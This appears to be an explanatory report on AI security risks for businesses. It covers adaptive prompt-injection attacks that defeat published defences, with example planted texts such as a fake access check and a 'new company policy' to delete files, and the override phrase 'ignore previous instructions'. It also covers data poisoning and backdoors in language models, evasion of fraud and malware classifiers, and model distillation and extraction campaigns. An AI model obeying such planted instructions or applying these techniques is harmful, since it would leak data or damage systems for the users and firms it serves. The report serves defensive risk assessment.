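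In their search method, a language model writes many versions of the planted text, a program tries each one on the defended system and scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. Another method uses reinforcement learning to update the attacking model's weights based on which attacks succeed. The team also held an online contest with more than 500 human attackers.

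| Defence | Approach | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Emphasise the trusted request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify the input | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classify the input | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent twice | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The first two defences had let through as little as 1% of fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2%. Of the other four, StruQ and Data Sentinel failed in every case tested. RPO and Circuit Breakers, which are meant to stop users from extracting harmful answers, failed against 96% to 100% of attacks.

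One planted text that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a routine access check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not help, because the planted text seemed to serve that request. The text used against MELON told any system that was only summarising the file to ignore the instructions, so the second run showed no sign of the attack. Another text said that a new company policy required the agent to log calendar changes by deleting a certain file. A classifier strict enough to catch that would also flag a lot of ordinary office mail.

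Human attackers were still more successful than automated ones. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search method succeeded in 69%, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

These percentages don't predict what would happen to the retailer. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and in the classifier tests the attacker saw the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Somebody who emails the retailer gets no score and often can't tell whether the agent read the message. But the study does show that a near-zero result on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a system can resist a determined attacker. A buyer should ask any vendor who quotes such a result whether the attacker was allowed to adapt.

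Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, goes further and argues that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because the attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Nasr and colleagues think classifiers still have some value against unsophisticated attackers. Both can be right, depending on the attacker. A 99% filter stops nearly all of a hundred pranksters who each try one old trick, but it mostly just adds work for a criminal group that can keep rewriting its email until something gets through.

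### Test results from 2026

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 shows how much a success rate depends on the test. Its first results come from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people devised in public contests. An attack succeeds if it makes the agent do something harmful, such as leak private data or move money. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most rivals.

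The comparison is useful because an outside firm ran it on many companies' models, though one of those companies made it public. The Claude models ran without their special protections against injection, so those protections don't explain their lead. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Nasr and colleagues' results give reason to distrust low scores on such tests.

Other tests in the same card used attackers who had practised on Claude models.

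| What Fable 5.1 was doing | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

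The safeguards in the first three rows are "probes", classifiers that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browsing test added a second classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. The zero in that test is encouraging, but Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and reused them without tuning them to Fable 5.1.

The coding tests are biased in the opposite direction, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had trained on the same 40 scenarios that it then attacked. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model. An ordinary criminal would not have a copy of the retailer's system to practise on, but a criminal who attacks a popular coding agent can install the same product and practise on that.

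When Anthropic's filter against cyber misuse flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the coding tests, Opus 4.8 was easier to inject, and every success by the stronger attacker came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, because the filter may have left it with the milder requests. A firm could easily create the same problem by sending some of its traffic to a cheaper or older model and testing only its best one.

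Models have become much more resistant to prompt injection in a year. In late 2025, a very strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100 on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate for Fable 5.1 within ten attempts is 0.7%, but the two models' figures aren't directly comparable because the benchmark changed in between. The success rate against Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0% when the model came out in July 2026 and 4.8% in September, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

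Comparisons within one version are more reliable. On the earlier version, the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On the later one, it fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Resistance to attacks seems to have improved even more when models use a computer through the screen. In February, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in that setting succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test was probably similar to the one in which attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2 of 14.

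The coding results are a reason not to read too much into this. VentureBeat also reported that Opus 4.6, with no safeguards, resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. Seven months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 91% of its attempts on the newer Opus 5. The model is unlikely to have become so much worse, so the earlier result probably reflected the limits of the weaker attacker used then.

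Filters account for part of the progress in browsing. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, where an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, 8.0% of attacks worked on Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, the improved safeguards cut the rate from 13.8% to 1.9%, which is lower than the rate for Opus 4.5 alone. The same model bought through a bare API may come without the filters, so a customer comparing prices should compare whole products.

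Anthropic has released newer models since Fable 5.1, but progress has been uneven. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, that model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported, with one regression in following malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on a small technology site, places the weakness in text that staff paste into the chat. If that is right, it is a problem for the retailer, because a clerk who pastes in a customer's email puts a stranger's words into the user's message, where a marker for untrusted text no longer applies.

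Hardly anyone tests some kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues describe injections along nine dimensions, such as whether the text takes effect only under a certain condition and whether it alters the agent's long-term memory. In the nine benchmarks they checked, 13% of the possible pairs of properties never appeared. When they modified 40 existing test cases to fill such gaps, they found successful attacks that the original cases had missed. An instruction stored in memory to take effect when the manager next pays an invoice may get past a defence that checks only where text came from, because by then the instruction looks like the agent's own notes.

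### Many attempts at a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63.4% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 99.3% after 500. It passes 50% at the 69th attempt. At 0.1% per attempt, it is still 39% after 500 attempts. An email costs almost nothing to send, so a failure rate that would look excellent in a test of medical diagnosis can be poor here.

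The formula needs independence, meaning that the result of one attempt tells nothing about the next. Real tests violate this.

| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
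| Opus 5, coding, older attacker, with probes | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The prediction is too high every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. Attacks succeed repeatedly in the easy scenarios but keep failing in others. With Fable 5.1, the older coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts overall. If that rate had applied equally to every scenario, all 40 would almost certainly have been breached within 200 attempts, but nine were not. A firm that puts an average rate into the formula will therefore tend to overestimate its chance of at least one breach. It may still underestimate that chance if its own system resembles one of the easy scenarios.

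An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the probability that an attack succeeds rises with each try, as it did in Nasr and colleagues' experiments.

Attacks on different victims are not independent either. Suppose a criminal sends a thousand companies the same email and the success rate is 1%. On average ten attacks succeed, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if all the companies use the same model, the 1% might mean that one wording in a hundred works on nearly all of them. Most campaigns would then achieve nothing, and an occasional one would hit hundreds of companies on the same day. That difference would matter much more to an insurer than to the furniture retailer.

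Monitoring can be worth as much as a better model because the attacker needs repeated attempts. Without monitoring, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt and unlimited patience eventually succeeds. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of success falls to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17%. Assuming a permanent shutout is generous for an emailer, who can come back under a new name, but more realistic for a customer who must log in with a verified account.

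Reducing the success rate per attempt is less effective than it looks if the attacker can keep trying. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, probes reduced the success rate against Opus 5 from 91% to 18% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios within the 200 attempts. The probes would have been a serious obstacle to an attacker with only one or two tries.

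### Attempts in the wild

It is harder to measure how often attackers try prompt injection outside laboratories. Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. They first looked for familiar phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions". Most of the hits were harmless, because many pages that contain an injection are articles about injection. Google's Gemini model then sorted the candidates by intent, and people reviewed the results.

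Much of the rest was mild. Some site owners had planted jokes that change an assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include certain facts or recommend their business over competitors. A few tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The malicious injections were attempts to steal data or delete the files on a user's computer. Google found these crude and mostly the work of individuals who seemed to be experimenting. It saw little sign of the advanced techniques that researchers had already published.

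Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published the percentage without the counts, so the rise may reflect a small number of pages. The attacks Google found were crude partly because of where and how it looked. The scan left out email, private documents and most social media, where an attacker with a particular victim in mind would be more likely to plant something, and a search that starts from familiar phrases will miss an attacker who avoids them.

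Check Point Research, part of a company that sells security products, counted detections in prompts for its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). Longer malicious texts became about five times as common between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all observed prompts in May. Check Point treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because text planted in documents tends to be longer than what an attacker types into a chat. This is plausible, but length is only indirect evidence. The count also depends on the detector's accuracy, and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would account for about half of the May figure. Comparing the fivefold rise with Google's 32% can't show that injections spread faster through prompts than on web pages, because the two counts cover different months and define an attack differently.

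Google and Check Point both counted attempts. Google counted text that some agent might one day read, and Check Point counted text on its way to a model. A planted instruction causes a loss only if an agent reads it, the model obeys it, the application permits the action, and the action harms someone. Gray Swan and Anthropic tested whether the model obeyed. Neither the counts nor the tests measure the cost of an incident, and some successful injections cause no loss, such as a prank that makes an assistant answer in a silly voice.

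Check Point's 1% of prompts and a 1% success rate from a system card describe different attacks, so multiplying them would not give the retailer a reliable rate of hijacked agents. The result, one hijacked agent for every 10,000 prompts, is likely to be too high for today's attackers. Gray Swan chose its 1,804 texts because they had worked on several models, while many of the texts in circulation are probably old tricks that a current model ignores. The estimate could be far too low if a competent group bought the same assistant and practised on it, and the retailer could not foresee that change from its past logs.

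## Adversarial inputs and poisoned training data

Prompt injection works on models that follow instructions. Many firms also use models that only sort or score things, and attackers can fool those too. The furniture retailer has one that gives every card order a fraud score between 0 and 1, and its application blocks any order that scores above 0.80.

### Fooling a fraud detector

Suppose a thief with a stolen card orders a $3,000 sofa at three in the morning, for delivery 400 miles from the cardholder's home. The model scores the order at 0.93 and the application blocks it. That afternoon, the thief orders a $400 lamp for pickup at a shop in the cardholder's town. This order scores 0.61 and goes through. The second order is an adversarial input because the thief changed the details to evade the model.

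In a poisoning attack, the thief corrupts the data before the model is trained on it. The retailer retrains its model every quarter on past orders and treats an order as honest if nobody disputes the payment. For a few months, the thief buys cheap items with their own money, always gift-wrapped and sent to a parcel locker. The retrained model learns to treat this combination as safe, and the thief then places the same kind of order with stolen cards. Researchers call this a backdoor, meaning that the model behaves normally until a particular signal appears in the input. The retailer's usual accuracy tests probably won't reveal it, because they are unlikely to include many gift-wrapped locker orders on stolen cards.

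The thief controls some of the model's inputs, such as the delivery address and the time, but not others, such as the retailer's internal risk rating. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for financial risk models, therefore limits its attacks to a list of fields an attacker may alter. It also repairs each altered record so that, for instance, a loan's payments still match its terms. Without such constraints, a test can produce impossible records, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard, and will tend to exaggerate the danger.

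The thief's method for finding a change that works depends on what they know. In a white-box attack, they know everything about the model and can run their own copy. They can compute its gradient, which shows how much a small change in each field would move the score, and alter the fields that help most. In a grey-box attack, they know some details, such as which vendor's product the retailer uses. They might train a substitute on similar data and hope that whatever fools the substitute also fools the original. In a black-box attack, they can only place orders and see what happens.

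Card-fraud models are hard for an outsider to attack. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which proposes a new attack on them, points out that a good substitute model usually requires labelled transactions, which are difficult to get. But a card thief can make up a new order from nothing, an advantage over malware authors, who have to start from a program and keep it working.

### The case that firms worry too much

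Researchers have published thousands of papers on ways to fool models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who included staff of Meta and Norton, argued that criminals rarely use these methods because simpler ones work. They searched a database of over 1,600 AI failures for "evasion" and got two results. Most of their evidence came from three cases.

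A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, which check in turn for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers often attack are used mainly in the content layer. A blocked spammer doesn't know which layer caught them, so they can't easily tell whether altering a picture helped.

The group also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that criminals use to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like attempts to fool it. The tricks were crude. 23 pages had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the company's name. The researchers found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient, though they concede that only the attackers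 could settle this. The sample would also miss the most effective adversarial pages, because the detector would have confidently classified them as harmless and no analyst would have seen them.

The remaining case was a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely.

| Place | Queries to the detectors | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two scientists, finished on day 42 |
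| 2nd | 343 | Not published |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably an automated script |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack in queries, and the winners' attack used the fewest. But it took about eight times as much working time as the third-place entry, which was a script. A limit on queries would therefore have stopped the script but not the winners, who relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work. AI agents that write and test attack code have probably made that expertise easier to obtain since 2021, so the timings are a poor guide to how long such an attack takes now.

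Criminals may also avoid these methods because few systems give them the access they need. Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI models what an outsider could access (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024).

| What an outsider could reach | Share of respondents | Attack this allows |
|---|---|---|
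| Training data | 6.6% | Poisoning |
| Training data and the model's inputs | 4.7% | Backdoor |
| The model itself and its inputs | 4.1% | White-box evasion |
| The model's inputs, but not necessarily the model | 34.6% | Black-box evasion |

Academic papers had assumed far more access. An earlier review covered 32 papers on backdoors, and in 20 of them the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Papers on black-box evasion often needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. More respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries or an unlimited number.

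The survey measured access, not attacks, and respondents could report only the routes they knew about. Some of those routes are indirect. For example, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, so an attacker could reach them by poisoning the original model, without touching their data. The survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are weak evidence about firms that rent a language model.

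Both studies are now several years old. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) asked professionals about these threats again in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, but had only 12 respondents and recruited some of them at a 2023 conference. The newer experiments are more informative.

### Thirteen bytes and 250 documents

An attack on Gmail shows that gradients can matter in practice. Google checks attachments with several specialised malware scanners, and a small model called Magika helps decide which scanner gets which file. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) used gradients to attack Magika. (This is a different team from the one that tested prompt-injection defences, though Milad Nasr led both.) By changing 13 bytes in parts of a file that don't affect how it works,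 they made Magika misidentify the file's type in 90% of cases. The attack was white-box but didn't require a break-in, because Google had published the weights that Gmail was using. With Google's permission, the team then successfully sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to its own account.

The demonstration was narrower than the 90% figure suggests. The team had to remove ".pdf" from the file's name, because Gmail seems to send named PDFs straight to the right scanner, and they chose a file that popular antivirus programs already missed. But computing a gradient was still the easier attack here, because fooling one small model meant the attacker didn't have to fool the much better scanners behind it.

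The older argument still holds in other fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) covers models that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't normally query these models or see their gradients, and the paper argues that most defences against gradient attacks on them use a lot of resources for little benefit.

The recent work on poisoning is more worrying, at least for firms that train on public data. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large language model would be an enormous amount of text. To test this, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary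 text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. If the poisoning worked, the model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced gibberish.

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 documents were too few. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where poisoned examples taught a model to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present.

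Teaching a model to write gibberish is very different from teaching it to leak data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could do the latter to a frontier model, and that frontier models are much larger than any in the experiment. In a related test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past whatever filters the developer uses.

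The number 250 may be quite wrong for a fraud model, which learns from tables of orders rather than text. But the retailer can no longer assume that a thief's few hundred orders are harmless just because there are millions of others.

### What a robust model is worth

A robust model is one that attackers can't easily fool. The best-known way to build one is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers to the altered inputs. This takes much more computing, and it usually makes the model worse at judging ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 paper by an academic and two practitioners from the security and consulting industries, argue that most firms shouldn't pay this price. Their cost model uses five quantities:

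- *A* is the accuracy of the ordinary model when nobody is attacking it.
- *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- *z* is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- *c*ₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, such as blocking an honest customer.
- *c*ₐ is the cost of a hostile error, such as accepting the thief's order.

The model assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The robust model gets hostile inputs wrong only as often as any other input, which is 1 − *A* + *z* of the time. The expected cost of errors per prediction is then:

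Ordinary model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*  
Robust model: *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

Compared with the ordinary model, the robust one avoids hostile errors worth *c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) and adds ordinary errors worth *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*. It breaks even when these are equal:

*c*ₐ · *p* · (*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ · (1 − *p*) · *z*

If both kinds of error cost the same, this simplifies to *z* = *Ap*. Suppose the retailer's model is 95% accurate and 1% of orders are attacks. The robust model may then lose at most 0.95 × 0.01, or 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. When the costs differ, solving for *z* gives

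*z* = *c*ₐ*pA* ÷ (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*)

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, that a firm with a 95% accurate model should accept.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Hostile error costs the same | Costs 10 times more | Costs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |

The 47.7 figure shows why the firm should not apply the formula mechanically. A fraud model that lost 47.7 points would be right about 47% of the time, worse than a coin toss. By the same arithmetic, the retailer would lose even less by refusing every order. If attacks are this common and this expensive, the firm should probably stop letting a model make the decision alone.

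Robust training also costs money. Raff and colleagues put the computing at 100 to over 1,000 times that of ordinary training. Let *D* be the extra cost per prediction. If robust training adds $1 million a year and the model judges 10 million orders, *D* is $0.10. The robust model now has to avoid enough hostile errors to cover both its additional ordinary errors and *D*:

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* + *D*

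With equal error costs *c*, this becomes

*c* = *D* ÷ (*Ap* − *z*)

If the robust model loses 0.5 points of accuracy, *c* is 0.10 ÷ (0.0095 − 0.005), so an error must cost over $22 before the robust model is worth buying. At a loss of 0.95 points or more, no error is expensive enough. (The paper's printed equation for this step has a minus sign where the derivation needs a plus, but its final formula is right.)

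The Gmail study provides some real values for *z*. Adversarial training against changes of up to 10 bytes reduced Magika's accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. If accuracy falls by two points and all errors are equally harmful, the training is worthwhile only if more than about 2% of files are attacks. If one file in 10,000 is an attack, an error on an attack file has to be about 206 times as harmful as an error on an ordinary one. That may be true of malware, but an attacker who changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded nearly every time, so Google might have lost accuracy and gained little protection.

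Google chose a cheaper defence for Gmail's version of the model, which now scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before reading them. This makes a substitute model trained without the key much less useful to an attacker. When Nasr and colleagues attacked this version using 512 substitutes, they had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file and doesn't greatly reduce accuracy. It stops helping if someone steals the key, so defending the model now depends partly on ordinary secret management.

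### Fixes outside the model

Raff and colleagues apply their cost model to nine combinations of attack and knowledge. They chose the values for an average company, using judgement rather than measurements.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Model inversion and theft | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

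They call an attack unrealistic if it is unlikely unless the victim is negligent. An impractical attack requires so much inside knowledge that anyone who had it would probably do something easier. A solvable attack has a good remedy that doesn't require a robust model. For model inversion, the remedy is to add carefully measured randomness to the model's answers. On this view, a robust model is worth considering only against evasion by people who don't have a copy of the model.

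Some of these verdicts now seem too strong. White-box evasion was practical against Gmail because Google had published the weights. The result with 250 documents makes it harder to call poisoning unrealistic, at least for a model trained on the public web. The paper itself describes a white-box attack on the antivirus program Cylance. An attacker could reverse-engineer the product, find text that it associated with safe programs and add that text to malware. The paper acknowledges that robust methods were one of the few good remedies, since anyone could obtain a copy of the software.

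In most of the paper's other cases, a change outside the model would have been enough. In one, criminals in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a government tax office and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. The paper's preferred fix is for people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key to prove who they are. A more robust face-recognition model might not have helped much, because the fakes were meant to look like real people.

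The retailer could similarly require a verified account for large orders, or phone the cardholder before any delivery worth more than $2,000. A thief can't get around the phone call by choosing a different delivery time. Frequent retraining also helps, because a trick that worked on the old model may fail on the new one.

Raff and colleagues suggest defending against poisoning by signing each training record together with its label, as publishers sign software packages, and by keeping old versions of the data to go back to. Signatures would expose an intruder who edits the training database, but not the thief's gift-wrapped orders, which were genuine purchases with correct labels when the retailer signed them.

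The paper also recommends that every firm check a random sample of its model's decisions by hand, because this gives a measured upper limit on *p*. If auditors find no attacks among 3,000 randomly chosen orders, the retailer can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%. The limit covers only attacks that an auditor would recognise.

The paper does recommend robust models, alongside these other fixes, for some organisations: governments and their suppliers, banks and other targets that offer a high reward, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products. It advises them to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then spend on robustness where the risk is highest. This advice doesn't cover a furniture shop that buys its fraud scores from a payment company, though it probably covers the payment company.

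### When attackers respond to success

The weakest assumption in the cost model is that *p* stays fixed. If 0.1% of the retailer's orders are attacks and error costs are equal, the formula allows a robust model to lose only about 0.1 points of accuracy. But *p* may be low because nobody has yet found a trick that works. A thief who finds one will repeat it and perhaps sell it to others. If *p* then rises to 3%, the acceptable loss rises to 2.85 points. As with prompt injection, the retailer can't tell from past logs what *p* would be once a successful trick is circulating.

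How quickly the retailer reacts matters just as much. Suppose attacks make up 3% of orders for two weeks, until someone notices and retrains the model, and 0.1% for the rest of the year. Attacks then average about 0.21% of orders over the year, and the acceptable loss is only 0.2 points. In this example, fast detection removes most of the reason to buy a robust model, and it also helps against attacks that nobody anticipated during training.

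If a robust model makes evasion unprofitable, some thieves will give up, but others may take over customers' accounts with stolen passwords. The formula counts the fraud that the robust model prevents but not the fraud that moves elsewhere. Attacks could also shift towards the model. Raff and colleagues expect that fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in as firms improve their ordinary security, so they want robustness on every company's long-term plan.

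The formula also overstates the benefit of robustness by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The paper cites tests in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time. At that rate, with *p* at 1% and equal error costs, the retailer should accept a loss of only 0.28 points instead of 0.95.

The formula doesn't fit poisoning, because a backdoor may go unused for a year and then work on every order the thief places, so there is no steady share of hostile inputs to measure. Expected annual loss is a better tool. The chance that someone poisons the data in a given year is very hard to estimate, but the retailer could limit the loss anyway by capping the total value of orders that the model may approve without human review. The cap would also limit losses from evasion.

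## Model extraction compared with theft of the weights

When a company sells access to a model, a rival can train an imitation on the model's answers (a model-level attack), or an intruder can steal the weights file (an infrastructure attack). Stealing the weights gives the attacker the original model rather than one that behaves like it.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A rival who does it without permission goes through roughly these steps:

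1. Get accounts with the company that runs the teacher, under false names if necessary.
2. Write thousands of tasks that need the skill it wants to copy, such as fixing bugs.
3. Send the tasks and save the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them.
4. Discard the bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
5. Train the student to reproduce the rest.

In the last step, the student reads a task *x* and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

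−Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the teacher's *t*-th token and *q* is the probability the student assigned to it. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.30 to the sum, and one with a probability of 50% adds 0.69. The sum shrinks as the student's predictions get closer to the teacher's answers.

The student learns only from the teacher's answers to the tasks, so it may lack skills that the tasks didn't require. A small student may also not have the capacity to learn everything a large teacher can do. The teacher's safety training is also unlikely to carry over, because a rival has little reason to collect refusals. Someone who steals the weights gets every skill, including those nobody has tested. They can remove the safety training with some further training and compute gradients for white-box attacks on the original.

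Small models are easier to copy exactly. Suppose a payment company sells fraud scores from a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each of 20 fields by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability *p*. Then

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀ + *b*

Each query gives the attacker one equation with 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The method needs precise scores. If the company returned only "approve" or "block", the attacker would need many more queries to find where the answer changes from one to the other.

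Nobody can recover a whole large language model this way, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two models. A language model's last layer turns a short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. For OpenAI's babbage model, the list had 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens. However many sets of scores an attacker collects, at most 2,048 of them can be independent, and the rest are weighted sums of those. The attacker can count the independent sets to find the length of the list, and use the sets themselves to recover the last layer, up to a change of coordinates.

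"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of two OpenAI models, babbage and the smaller ada, for less than $20. The attack also revealed the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them. A rival would have gained little from the last layer alone, because it can't answer questions without the rest of the model.

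### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' requests. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

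| Accused company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
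| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one campaign |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

The table is a poor measure of growth because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting campaigns. It also leaves out the 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June. According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, that count ran from April 22 to June 5, so it overlaps with the 151 million.

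Two of the seven companies got Claude's answers without questioning it themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts that intermediaries had saved from their own users, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' conversations. Extraction through purchased transcripts is especially hard to stop because the questions came from real people who wanted the answers.

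The most valuable part of an answer is the model's reasoning, which Anthropic doesn't return in full. Its service instead returns a coded reference that Claude can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tried a different trick in each of over 12,000 requests, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Attackers refine prompt injections in much the same way.

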